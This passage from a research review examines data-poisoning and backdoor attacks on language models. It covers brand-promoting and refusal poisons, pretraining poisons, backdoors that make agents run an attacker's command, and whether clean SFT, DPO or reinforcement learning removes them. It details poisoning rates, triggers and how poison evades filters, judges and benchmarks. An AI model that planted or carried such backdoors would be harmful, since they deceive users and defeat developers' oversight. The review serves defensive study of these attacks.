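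The middle-sized OPT model learned to refuse fastest, whereas larger models were easier to poison with brand names. Every model gave fewer than 500 informative refusals on the roughly 15,000 requests, or less than about 3.3%. These refusals are weaker evidence of poisoning than the brand results, because ordinary models also refuse some requests. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, Phi-2 and Gemma-2b gave informative refusals to 2.3% and 1.2% of requests after clean instruction tuning. That paper used different models and a different judge, so its figures are only a rough guide to OPT's normal refusal rate. A more elaborate hidden instruction, which told the helper to play a "cautious assistant", increased refusals in the smallest OPT model.

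The crude version of this attack replaced responses with one fixed apology. Models trained on it gave fewer informative refusals as the poisoning rate rose, but that count excludes the apology because it gives no specific reason. Shu and colleagues' other measurements suggest that these models refused quite often. In the largest model, the score for how closely an answer relates to its request fell from 0.68 to 0.60. The apology itself scores only 0.04, so replacing one answer in eight with it would produce about the same drop. AutoPoison's advantage may therefore come mostly from more convincing refusals rather than more frequent ones.

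### How well the poison blends in

Shu and colleagues used three automatic measures to compare the poison with ordinary data. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model, here a chat model called Vicuna-7B. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 4 means that the model's average uncertainty about each token was equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means more fluent text. Another model turns the instruction and the response into vectors, and the coherence score is the cosine of the angle between them. It is close to 1 when the two texts are about the same thing. MAUVE compares a collection of texts with a reference collection and reaches 1 when the two have the same distribution.

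The 5,200 responses in the poisoning pool scored as follows.

| Responses | Perplexity | Coherence | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.90 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Brand, AutoPoison | 4.86 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Brand, crude insertion | 7.38 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Refusal, AutoPoison | 3.68 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Refusal, fixed apology | 8.32 | 0.04 | 0.004 |

A filter that discards improbable text would catch the crude poisons more readily than AutoPoison's. AutoPoison's refusals are even more fluent than the original data. But on the other two measures, its brand answers look less normal than the crude ones, because random insertion leaves most of the original response intact while the helper, GPT-3.5-turbo, writes a new one. GPT-4 wrote the original responses, so part of that gap may come from the two models' different styles rather than from the promotion of McDonald's. Clean answers from GPT-3.5-turbo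 would have separated the two effects, but the comparison doesn't include them.

Each refusal reads well, but the low MAUVE score shows that thousands of them together look very different from a normal set of answers. A developer who counted refusals in the training data might notice them even if no single one looked wrong.

The same measures changed little in the trained models' own answers. For the largest OPT model with 10% brand poison, perplexity rose from 2.55 to 2.78, coherence fell from 0.68 to 0.66 and MAUVE stayed at 0.81. These scores are weak evidence of how natural the advertising answers are, because they are averages over all answers and more than nine in ten of those contain no brand. If coherence fell by 0.2 in 5% of answers, for example, the average would drop by only 0.01.

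### Benchmark scores

Shu and colleagues also ran standard tests on the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model with 10% of its data poisoned.

| Test | Clean model | Brand poison | Refusal poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, single-answer accuracy (%) | 25.2 | 26.3 | 25.6 |
| MMLU, average accuracy (%) | 25.39 | 25.36 | 25.36 |
| MT-Bench, GPT-4's rating | 2.03 | 2.14 | 2.14 |

TruthfulQA tests whether a model can pick out true statements, MMLU tests knowledge of 57 subjects, and MT-Bench uses a strong model to rate answers from 1 to 10. Chance could explain all of the differences.

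But this model had little ability to lose. The clean model scored no better on MMLU than the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and its MT-Bench rating was also near the bottom of the scale. The results support the claim that a developer would see no warning in a weak model's scores, but they don't show whether the same is true of a capable model.

*Exploiting LLM Quantization* reports that Phi-2 scored 56.8% on MMLU before the attack, while poisoned versions that named McDonald's in 36% to 45% of answers scored about 52%. The poisoned versions also used lower-precision weights, which can itself reduce accuracy, so the poison may account for only part of the loss.

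### Would a reader or a reward model notice?

Shu and colleagues argue that users would find the attack hard to spot because the answers still follow the instructions. That is plausible for a themed dinner party, or for a list of hot-spring villages that ends by suggesting a quick bite at McDonald's, but less so for some of their other examples. Asked for Sweden's most famous companies, a poisoned model put McDonald's first. Asked to explain some data-storage terms to a five-year-old, another talked about taking "your McDonald's files" to the restaurant. Readers would surely notice some of these, though they might blame an ordinary chatbot error. The paper reports examples and automatic scores, but no test on readers.

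The brand barely affected the ratings given by a model acting as judge. In this test, GPT-3.5-turbo answered MT-Bench questions with the hidden instruction in place, and two models rated the answers.

| Answers by the helper | GPT-4's rating | GPT-3.5-turbo's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8.07 | 8.93 |
| With the brand | 7.95 | 8.29 |
| Needless refusal | 4.36 | 6.71 |

GPT-4 lowered its score by about a tenth of a point when an answer mentioned the brand, which is tiny compared with the normal spread of about three points between answers. GPT-3.5-turbo lowered its score by more. One advertisement that Chaudhari and colleagues planted reads like advice, which gives a rater little to object to. A customer complains of cuts from a badly made glass, and the summary suggests looking for alternatives at "Gibble Shopping".

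Refusals differ from brand mentions, but Shu and colleagues still call them stealthy because the ratings of clean answers vary widely and the poison makes up a small part of the data. That argument is reasonable for a filter that examines examples one at a time. It is weaker for preference training, where a judge compares two responses to the same question and would normally prefer the one that answers it. Preference training therefore seems more likely to remove needless refusals than brand mentions. These ratings can't show whether it would also remove brand mentions, because a reward model might learn a small but steady preference for the version without the advertisement.

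### Clean training after the poison

The AutoPoison experiments end with the poisoned fine-tuning. The OPT models received no preference training or reinforcement learning before or after it.

*Exploiting LLM Quantization* includes a later clean stage, but the attacker carries it out. Quantization stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. The attacker first trains a model on AutoPoison's 5,200 poisoned examples, then trains it on clean examples from the same dataset. During the clean stage, the attacker keeps every weight within the range that rounds to the same value as before. The model therefore behaves well at full precision, but the poisoned behavior returns when a user quantizes it.

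| Model | McDonald's mentions at full precision (%) | After quantization (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.13 | 35.7–45.3 |
| Gemma-2b | 0.13 | 65.9–74.7 |

Clean supervised training thus reduced a strong tendency to mention the brand almost to the normal level, even though the weights could move only within narrow ranges. Similarly, with the refusal poison, both models had a refusal rate of 0.7% at full precision and between 23% and 39% after quantization. The attack also worked on Phi-3, which had already had safety training, raising brand mentions to as much as 72.3% after quantization.

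Whether the poison returns depends on the restriction the attacker places on clean training. In a parallel test with a poison that makes a model write insecure code, the compressed model was at least as secure as the full one after clean training without the restriction. A developer who unknowingly trained on AutoPoison's data wouldn't apply this restriction in later stages. But they would also have no particular reason to choose clean examples from the dataset that the attacker had poisoned, and the experiment doesn't show how well less closely matched data would remove the poison.

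## Do preferences planted in pretraining survive later alignment?

The virtual prompt injection and AutoPoison experiments included no further training after the models were poisoned. The closest experiments that did continue training put the poison in the pretraining text instead. They are relevant because the planted behaviour is very similar. The model favours one product over its rival, or a false statement over a true one, whenever a user asks about the two, with no special trigger needed. The poisoned models then go through clean SFT, followed in one case by clean DPO.

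It is unclear whether poison planted in pretraining should be easier or harder to remove than poison planted during SFT. The pretraining poison has to survive both SFT and DPO, while the SFT poison may have to survive only DPO. But the pretraining experiments also used far more poison. The largest dose was 100 million tokens, or 0.1% of 100 billion, while the 520 examples that slanted Alpaca against Joe Biden contained perhaps 100,000 tokens.

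### Rival brands and false facts

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, built models of five sizes from scratch, ranging from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. They used the code of OLMo, the forerunner of Olmo 3, and trained each model on 100 billion tokens, about 5% of a full OLMo training run. Poison made up 0.1% of those tokens and appeared at random points in the training data.

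They chose 50 pairs of competing products and 50 factual comparisons. For products, they picked the favoured side at random, such as Pfizer over Moderna or Netflix over Amazon Prime Video. For facts, they always favoured the wrong answer, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest. GPT-4o wrote 50 questions for each pair, with one answer for each side. Forty questions per pair went into the poison as short chats that ended in the planted answer. The other ten were kept for testing, so the model was tested on new questions about comparisons it had already seen.

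All 100 pairs appear to have shared one budget of 0.1% of the training data. If so, each pair received about 0.001%, or a million tokens. Forty short chats don't fill a million tokens, so each chat must have appeared hundreds of times during training.

The clean stages followed a recipe Meta used for Llama 3. SFT used OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, and the preferred responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of preference pairs on helpfulness and harm. DPO then used the same two datasets. Zhang and colleagues also put unpoisoned models through both stages as controls.

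The poisoned models favoured the planted answer more often than the unpoisoned ones did, for both products and facts, and the difference remained after DPO. Zhang and colleagues published the increases as bar charts without exact figures, on a scale that ends at 25 percentage points, so the poison changed the net result on at most about a quarter of the questions. They saw no clear pattern by model size.

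Zhang and colleagues charted results only for models that had gone through SFT. They printed only sample outputs from the models before SFT, so their experiment shows that some of the preference remained but not how much SFT had already removed.

### What counts as a preference

Zhang and colleagues did not have the models write answers and count the biased ones. For each test question $x$, they took the planted answer $y^{+}$ and the opposite answer $y^{-}$, and counted the model as biased on that question if

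$$\pi_\theta(y^{+}\mid x) > \pi_\theta(y^{-}\mid x)$$

The reported shift is the percentage of questions on which this holds for the poisoned model minus the percentage for the unpoisoned model after the same training. The subtraction matters because even a model with no planted preference will favour the attacker's brand about half the time.

Comparing the probabilities of two opposing sentences gives weaker evidence of bias than the slanted answers that Alpaca wrote about Biden. Suppose a user asks whether HP or Epson makes more ink-efficient printers, and the model nearly always replies that it depends on the printer. If the model gives "HP makes more ink-efficient printers than Epson" a probability of two in a million and the reverse a probability of one in a million, it counts as biased, although almost no user would ever read either sentence. The measure also ignores the size of the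 gap, so it can miss bias that an attack adds. If an attack turns a slight preference for HP into a strong one, the score doesn't change.

The planted preferences did sometimes appear in ordinary text. After SFT and DPO, the 7-billion-parameter model answered that Texas is slightly smaller than California and gave areas in square miles as support, though Texas is more than 50% larger. Before SFT, a poisoned model recommended HP over Epson for high-volume printing and gave several plausible reasons. But these are selected samples, and Zhang and colleagues didn't report how often such answers occurred.

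### How much clean instruction tuning removes

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) later measured the same kind of preference before and after SFT. They used three of the product pairs (Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna) and trained separate models for each, with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They wrote 60 examples per pair by hand, put 40 in the poison and kept 20 for testing. For the clean SFT, they used the chat and safety portions of Olmo 3's instruction data. They did no preference training.

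The table compares each poisoned model with an unpoisoned model of the same size. It gives the increase in preference for the planted brand, in percentage points, averaged over the three pairs. Poisoning rates are shares of all pretraining tokens.

| Parameters | 0.1% poison, before SFT | 0.1% poison, after SFT | 0.001% poison, before SFT | 0.001% poison, after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
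| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 11.2 | 2.3 |

Clean SFT removed most of the effect, and more of it in larger models. With 0.1% poison, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the largest about 14%. The largest model preferred the planted brand in 71.5% of comparisons before SFT. After SFT, it did so in 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for its unpoisoned counterpart.

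The larger models kept less of the planted preference even though they had trained on more poison. Graf and colleagues gave each model about 40 training tokens per parameter, so at the 0.1% poisoning rate the largest trained on some 52 million poisoned tokens and the smallest on fewer than 3 million. Extra poison also had little lasting effect. In the largest model, a hundredfold increase raised the shift after SFT from 2.3 points to 2.6.

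A remaining gap of two or three points is close to what chance could produce with 20 test questions for each of three pairs. Graf and colleagues also tested a rate of 0.01%, and at all three rates the two largest models stayed above their controls after SFT. That looks like a small real effect, but the three results for each size share a single control model, so an unusually low score for that control would widen all three gaps.

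These figures don't contradict Zhang and colleagues, who counted any measurable difference from an unpoisoned model as persistence. By that standard, a difference of 2.6 points would count if it were not due to chance. The lowest rate in the table is the closest match to their experiment, because it gives a single pair roughly the same share of the data as each of their 100 pairs had. The two teams used different SFT data, and neither varied it, so it is unclear whether a larger or more varied instruction dataset would remove more of the planted preference.

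How well the poison lasted depended on its format. In the experiments above, the planted claims appeared as chats with the speakers labelled. When Graf and colleagues removed all labels and left a question followed by an answer, the largest model shifted almost as much before SFT, by 18.2 points, but the effect had disappeared afterwards (−0.3). With the plain labels "Q" and "A", a shift of 2.2 points remained after SFT. Perhaps SFT does less to change a preference the model learned in something like its final chat format. Poison in instruction data always comes as a request and a response, in exactly the format the developer has chosen, so it may last better than the unlabelled claims did.

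The 0.1% rate is probably higher than an attacker could achieve. Graf and colleagues estimate that public comments could carry poison into 0.13% of the web pages that reach a training set, but their comments averaged 37.5 words, a small part of most pages, so the share of poisoned tokens would be much lower. However, claims about brands are hard to clean out of the data. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. In a test of this practice, the planted claim survived in 65.3% of documents, compared with 6.7% for a jailbreak trigger and 1.2% for strings of random characters.

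### Why the jailbreak did not persist

Zhang and colleagues planted three other behaviours at the same 0.1% rate, each with a rare-string trigger. Three of their four attacks persisted.

| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Result after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Rare string | Up to 100% of responses to prompts with the trigger |
| Repeating the user's prompt, which may be private | Rare string | Larger models leaked more than unpoisoned ones did under a hand-written extraction attack |
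| Preferring a product or a false fact | None | More frequent than in unpoisoned models |
| Complying with harmful requests | Rare string | No measurable increase in unsafe answers |

In the published version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues report that the poisoned models could not reliably produce the jailbroken answers even before any safety training. The models had never properly learned the behaviour, so its absence after SFT and DPO does not show that safety training removes jailbreaks but leaves opinions alone. In the 2024 preprint, they had written that "conventional safety fine-tuning overwrites the backdoor", but they dropped this explanation from the published version.

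Part of the reason is that the models were weak. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight standard benchmarks, compared with 63% for the fully trained OLMo of the same size. When a prompt asked for help with smuggling drugs and included the trigger, the poisoned model rambled, neither refusing nor giving usable help. After alignment, the trigger still often made the model's output incoherent. The model had apparently learned to respond unusually to the trigger but not to write a coherent harmful answer, which takes much more capability than producing gibberish or repeating text.

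The models' weakness can't be the whole explanation, because the same models did learn the product preferences. Learning those was a narrower task, since they covered only 50 comparisons, each of which appeared in training in 40 wordings, whereas the jailbreak had to work on any harmful request.

The tests also differed in difficulty. A model counted as jailbroken only if it wrote a whole response that a safety classifier judged unsafe, but it counted as biased about printers if it assigned a higher probability to one prewritten sentence than to another. The second test can therefore detect a partly learned behavior that the first would miss. Zhang and colleagues might have measured some effect from the jailbreak too if they had compared the probability of a harmful answer with that of a refusal.

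Their experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether alignment removes a well-learned jailbreak. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean DPO can deactivate a well-learned backdoor from SFT.

### False facts in models that knew the true ones

The models in these experiments were trained on the poison during their initial pretraining. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) instead started with models that already gave the right answers. It used four sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and continued their pretraining on text about 52 simple facts. Some of the text was true and some was false, such as the claim that the tiger is the fastest animal. The text came in several styles, including news reports, forum posts and encyclopedia entries.

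Churina and colleagues examined the models' written answers as well as their probabilities, so their study is better evidence of what a user would see.

| False share of the text about the facts (%) | Answers that gave the planted falsehood (%) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5–9 |
| 50 | 27–33 |
| 90 or 100 | More than 55, up to about 64 |

Between 25% and 35% of answers usually matched neither the true option nor the false one, and that share changed little as the amount of poison increased. The models were therefore replacing right answers with wrong ones rather than becoming less certain.

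A 10% share here differs from 10% of a pretraining dataset because this text covered only the 52 facts. It corresponds to $s$, the poisoned fraction of what the model reads on one topic, in the blending formula for virtual prompt injection. The results loosely follow that formula. If 30% of answers match neither option, the planted falsehood makes up about 10% of the remaining answers when a tenth of the text is false, and about 43% when half of it is. An attacker who wants to change a well-documented fact would have to compete with all the correct statements of it.

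Poisoning had not entirely erased the true answers. Churina and colleagues replaced a poisoned model's internal activity at one layer with the clean model's activity on the same question. This restored the preference for the right answer in up to 56.8% of cases, mostly when they replaced activity in the later layers. The replacement helped less when a model preferred the falsehood more strongly. The figure doesn't predict what SFT or DPO would restore, because neither has a clean copy of the model to draw on. Churina and colleagues did not try either after the poisoning.

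The researchers ran two tests related to alignment, TruthfulQA and one based on HH-RLHF. Scores did not change significantly in six of eight comparisons, so a developer who relied on such tests could easily miss the false facts. Scores on a common-sense test, however, fell sharply. After more than 1,000 training steps, the models still gave the planted answers, but when asked to justify them they often repeated themselves or produced fragments. The training was harsher than a realistic update, which would mix the false claims with much other text and so might protect both the model's fluency and its knowledge.

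### A backdoor that survived three clean stages

None of these experiments with preferences or facts included reinforcement learning. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed a pretraining poison through SFT, DPO and then RLVR, using the GRPO algorithm, but the behaviour they planted was very different from an opinion. Their models were agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a user's computer, and the poison made them issue one fixed command that downloads and runs the attacker's program.

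Hu and colleagues trained models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison. One version of the backdoor had a rare string as its trigger, and the other had an ordinary string, a file path containing the word "anthropic". The file path is the closer parallel to a topic trigger, since it might well occur in a user's request and set off the backdoor without the user knowing. The path trigger also worked with paths that were absent from the poison.

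The success rates after all three clean stages were as follows.

| Parameters | Ordinary string (%) | Rare string (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 10.5 |

With the ordinary string, the largest model's rate hardly changed between stages. It was 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after GRPO. With the rare string, it was 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. These are averages over three training runs. One run with the rare string ended at 20.0%, so the changes between stages are too small to mean much given the variation between runs. Unpoisoned models never issued the command.

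These percentages are higher than a user's risk on any one request, because Hu and colleagues let the agent try each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the command appeared at least once. A score of 92.7% is possible even if a single try succeeds only about 8% of the time. This measure suits an attacker who needs to succeed only once. The effect of a slanted opinion depends on how many ordinary answers carry the slant, so these figures aren't comparable to the 44.5% of Alpaca's answers that were negative about Biden.

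The backdoor grew stronger with model size, while the brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted faded faster in larger models. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models better retain a rare association between a trigger and a command. A preference between two car makers may behave differently because ordinary text contains many other opinions about both. SFT weakened the brand preferences but strengthened the backdoor, which had been nearly inactive after pretraining because the models had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests.

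The wording of the poison mattered even more than the later training. The figures above come from the stronger of two wordings. With the weaker one, the largest model reached only 3.2% on the ordinary string after the same three stages. Both taught a fixed string that the model could memorize. Hu and colleagues leave open whether behaviour that the model must compose anew for each request, such as a slanted answer, would last as well.

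## Does clean preference training erase a poison planted in instruction data?

Clean preference training can erase the poison, at least when the poison makes a model comply with harmful requests. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues planted such a backdoor through SFT data and then ran a clean stage of either DPO or PPO. After SFT, 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the backdoor work on more than 90% of harmful requests. After either clean stage, it worked on almost none. The few experiments that come close to testing slanted opinions and brand mentions give less reassuring results.

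Sanderson and colleagues used Llama-3 8B and three models from Alibaba's later Qwen3 family, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 24,500 examples, of which 20,000 came from Alpaca and 4,500 paired a harmful request with a refusal. To poison an example, they added a fixed sentence to the harmful request, asking for an honest answer and no games, and replaced the refusal with a compliant response. Few users would type that exact plain-English sentence, so it works as a rare-string trigger.

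The paper's SFT poisoning rates are percentages of the refusal examples only. A rate of 2% means 90 poisoned examples, or 0.37% of the whole SFT dataset, and a rate of 0.5% means 22 or 23 examples, or about 0.09%. Both numbers are much smaller than the 520 examples that slanted Alpaca against Joe Biden.

Sanderson and colleagues used the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF for the clean stage. It consists largely of conversations in which people try to get a chatbot to produce something harmful, with a human judgement of which of two replies was less harmful. They used the same pairs for DPO and for training PPO's reward model.

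They then gave each model 250 new harmful requests with the trigger attached. Compliance was near zero at every model size after either clean DPO or clean PPO. For the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, it was 0% after clean DPO even when 180 of the refusal examples (4%) were poisoned.

This count treats a nonsensical response as a failed attack, so a model that clean training had merely damaged would appear free of the poison. But Sanderson and colleagues also scored the responses with an unpoisoned reward model, and after clean DPO the scores with and without the trigger overlapped. If the model had produced nonsense whenever the trigger was present, the two sets of scores would probably have differed.

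The clean pairs did not contain the trigger, but they still changed how the model responded to it, probably because a harmful request is much the same with or without the trigger, which is a single extra sentence. Preference training on thousands of harmful requests made the model more likely to refuse and less likely to comply, and this change carried over to requests with the trigger.

### Removed or only switched off?

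Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training "deactivates rather than eliminates" the backdoor. Their reason is that the SFT poison made a difference again once they also poisoned the preference data, which they did by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in some pairs and adding the trigger to the prompt. The results for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 were as follows.

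| SFT poison (% of refusal examples) | DPO poison (% of preference pairs) | Compliance with triggered requests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 92.8 |
| 0 | 2 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 60.8 |

The paper treats the second and fourth rows as having the same total poisoning rate, 1.5%, but the percentages refer to different datasets. The harmlessness part of HH-RLHF has roughly 42,000 training pairs. If Sanderson and colleagues used all of them, the attack on DPO alone took about 640 poisoned pairs, while the more successful split attack took fewer poisoned examples, about 425 pairs and 22 SFT examples.

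With the DPO poison held at 1% and the SFT poison removed, the attack's success rate fell short of 100%. It was presumably no higher than the 92.8% achieved with a larger dose of DPO poison, so the SFT poison probably added at least seven percentage points. The split attack also reached a high success rate earlier in DPO training. Starting from a poisoned SFT model evidently helps an attacker who can also poison the preference data.

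The split attack does not show that a trace of the backdoor survives *clean* DPO, because its poisoned pairs were scattered through the preference data and could reinforce the backdoor from the start, before the clean pairs could erase it. A fair test of whether the backdoor lies dormant would finish a clean DPO stage before trying to revive the behaviour.

In one experiment, Sanderson and colleagues tested whether a poisoned reward model could revive a backdoor after clean preference training. They trained Llama-3 8B with poisoned SFT, then clean DPO, then PPO using a reward model trained on pairs of which 5% were poisoned. The backdoor did not return, and the result for Qwen3 8B was similar. Without the clean DPO stage, the same poisoning produced a working backdoor in the larger models, so the clean stage had a lasting effect. However, PPO may be a poor tool for reviving a backdoor because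 it can only reinforce responses that the model still sometimes writes. A more sensitive test would add a few poisoned SFT examples after the clean stage and compare how fast a previously poisoned model and a never-poisoned one learn from them.

Another experiment gives weak evidence that traces of an SFT backdoor can survive DPO. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned 1% of Llama's SFT data with one trigger and 1% of its DPO data with another. After DPO, responses to harmful requests without a trigger averaged 1.14 on the clean reward model's scale. The average fell to −5.23 with the DPO trigger, but only to 0.44 with the SFT trigger. Nothing in the preference data would reinforce the SFT trigger, so the small drop might be a remnant of the original backdoor. It might equally be a side effect of the DPO poison, which could have taught the model to respond a little to any odd sentence at the end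 of a request. Testing the SFT trigger on a model with only the DPO poison would distinguish between these explanations. When PPO replaced DPO, the SFT trigger had no measurable effect.

The evidence thus supports only the claim that poisoned preference data can preserve an SFT backdoor that clean preference data would have suppressed, which is narrower than "deactivated" suggests.

This was clearer with PPO than with DPO. In Llama-3 8B, the trigger affected the scores only when both the SFT data and the reward model's data were poisoned. The smallest Qwen3 model resisted the trigger even when both were poisoned, with 10% of the reward model's pairs affected.

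### The preference data matched the poison

The planted behaviour in these experiments was compliance with harmful requests, and the clean preference data were about harmful requests, so few datasets would oppose the poison more directly. The SFT data also included more than 4,300 unpoisoned refusals, so the backdoor was a narrow exception to a rule the model had otherwise learned well.

Preference training does not oppose a favourable opinion of a company in this way. One of the HH-RLHF pairs that the paper prints mentions Joe Biden, but the user is asking how to ambush him. Training a model to prefer the unhelpful answer teaches it nothing about whether its account of his health care plan is fair. The virtual prompt injection data also contained hardly any honest answers about Biden, so the slant in that model was closer to a rule than an exception.

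A limited search of the literature found no study that trains a model on the virtual prompt injection or AutoPoison data and then runs clean DPO or RLHF. Yan and colleagues added clean examples about Biden, but to the same SFT dataset as the poison. Draganov and colleagues, who also steer sentiment through SFT data, assume a developer who filters the data beforehand and audits the model afterwards, but they do not list preference training among the safeguards.

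Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, came close to running the missing experiment. They mostly studied poisoned preference data, but for comparison they planted mentions of Tesla, Starbucks, Trump and immigration in SFT data, with a short everyday question as the trigger. These attacks raised the share of answers that mentioned the target by an average of 86 percentage points for Phi-2, 95 for Llama-3 8B and 97 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Poisoning the preference data instead produced average increases of 4, 43 and 82 points. Fu and colleagues do not make clear whether the models with poisoned SFT data then went through clean preference training. The brand mentions would be among the most persistent on record if they did, but otherwise the figures show only how strong the poison was before anyone tried to remove it.

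### Recommendations that outlasted DPO

One experiment does follow a topic-triggered poison through clean DPO. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) attacked models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers often train such models by SFT on public collections of worked solutions. The attack changes only the reasoning in a few of these solutions and leaves the questions and correct final answers unchanged, so checking the answers doesn't reveal it.

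For example, the reasoning on an organic chemistry problem might mention in passing that an invented textbook, *The Organic Chemist*, explains the relevant principle well. With 10 altered solutions among 1,000, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model recommended the book in 79% of its answers about how to study organic chemistry and never on other subjects. The planted recommendation could also concern a subject unrelated to the altered solutions. In another run, chemistry solutions that digressed to praise a privacy service led the model to recommend it in 69% of its answers about online privacy. Although the recommendation is hidden in the reasoning, this is otherwise content injection with a topic trigger, so it is closer to the Biden and McDonald's attacks than a jailbreak is.

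Chaudhari and colleagues ran the DPO test on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, using 10,000 pairs of correct and incorrect mathematical reasoning. They tracked the planted behaviour and the model's scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems.

| Stage | Planted behaviour (%) | GPQA (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After poisoned SFT | 60 | 32.0 | 63.8 |
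| After one pass of DPO | 56 | 31.3 | 61.8 |
| After two passes of DPO | 51 | 30.3 | 51.2 |

Most of the planted behaviour survived. The nine-point decline is uncertain, because the paper's success rates rest on 100 test questions and chance alone could produce much of a difference that size. The second pass also lowered the model's mathematics score by more than ten points, even though the preference data was about mathematics, so any real decline in the planted behaviour may have happened only because the training was damaging the model in general. Chaudhari and colleagues suspect that the style of reasoning in the preference pairs conflicted with the style in the poisoned solutions, so the model unlearned some useful skills along with the planted behaviour.

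They do not name the planted behaviour in this run. It was probably a recommendation, because their other type of attack, teaching a false scientific concept, reached only 43% even in the much larger model. The table also doesn't include an unpoisoned model after the same DPO. However, the unpoisoned 14-billion-parameter model never showed the behaviour, and a model is unlikely to recommend a specific nonexistent book unless it was trained to.

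Clean DPO removed a jailbreak backdoor when the preference pairs dealt with harmful requests, but left a different poison largely in place when the pairs dealt with mathematics. These results suggest that preference training corrects what its data cover, though the two experiments also differ in their models, triggers and form of poison. Nobody has yet planted one bias and then varied only the subject of the preference data.

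Mathematics pairs are also an easy case for the attacker, because a developer's usual preference data cover general requests, some of which might well ask for advice on what to read or buy. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that a developer would need specialised preference data to remove the behaviour without losing useful skills. That doesn't help much if the developer doesn't know which product the attacker chose.

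### When honest judges prefer the biased answer

Preference pairs that do cover the topic can also make a bias worse. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) showed this in *Alignment Tampering* with a bias towards the word "AI". They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on answers to prompts containing "can you". Some were good answers that mentioned AI, whatever the question, and others were poor answers that didn't.

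The preference stage was not poisoned. The model wrote four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, and GPT-4.1 ranked them by helpfulness and harmlessness. When two responses had similar content, GPT-4.1 ranked the one without "AI" higher 79.4% of the time. But this model's better responses were usually the biased ones containing "AI". In 41.2% of the resulting pairs, only the chosen response contained the word, and in 0.12% only the rejected one did. With human judges, the figures were 36.1% and 1.3%.

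A preference label records which response won, but not why. The reward model therefore learned to score responses higher for containing the word "AI" as well as for quality. The share of the model's answers containing "AI" rose from 19.4% before preference training to nearly all of them after PPO or DPO.

Hahm and colleagues also planted brand promotion (Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike) and political messages such as populism. They tested these only with best-of-N sampling, which involves no further training. The model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. All the biases became more frequent as the number of answers grew. This suggests that PPO or DPO would amplify them too, but they showed this only for the keyword.

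The result depends on how much better the biased answers are than the unbiased ones. When they were slightly better, best-of-N sampling still raised the keyword's frequency from 11.0% to 33.2%. When they were no better, the frequency did not rise, and biased answers were rejected slightly more often than they were chosen.

The small poisons create no such gap in the attacker's favour. Hahm and colleagues trained the model to answer badly whenever it wasn't biased, which takes far more control than slipping in a few hundred examples. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, the Biden slant lowered the ratings GPT-4 gave, and the McDonald's mentions left them almost unchanged. The reasoning in *Alignment Tampering* suggests that preference training with a judge who compared the poisoned model's own answers would tend to reduce the Biden slant and change the McDonald's mentions at most slightly, in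 either direction. An attacker could improve their chances by making the poisoned examples unusually good, since even a small advantage was enough to spread the keyword.

Reinforcement learning without human preferences can have a similar effect. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, the SFT poison trained Qwen3-8B to consult the attacker's server, and the developer's clean reinforcement learning rewarded this behaviour because the server supplied correct answers. The server also added recommendations for one brand of 3D printer, which the model copied into its rewarded responses. During training, the brand's share of mentions on 103 separate questions about printers rose from 7% to 68%, while the share of the brand it had originally mentioned most fell from 64% to 21%. The bias appeared even when the model did not contact the server.

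This needs a server that stays reachable throughout training, so it goes beyond data poisoning. The brand attack also failed on Claude Haiku 4.5, which identified the recommendation as advertising and declined to copy it. The paper infers from the mechanism that, in general, reinforcement learning amplifies a planted behaviour that increases reward, suppresses one that reduces it, and would not amplify one unrelated to reward. A slight slant on a political topic is probably unrelated to reward when the rewards come from mathematics or code.

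### Alignment that came before the poison

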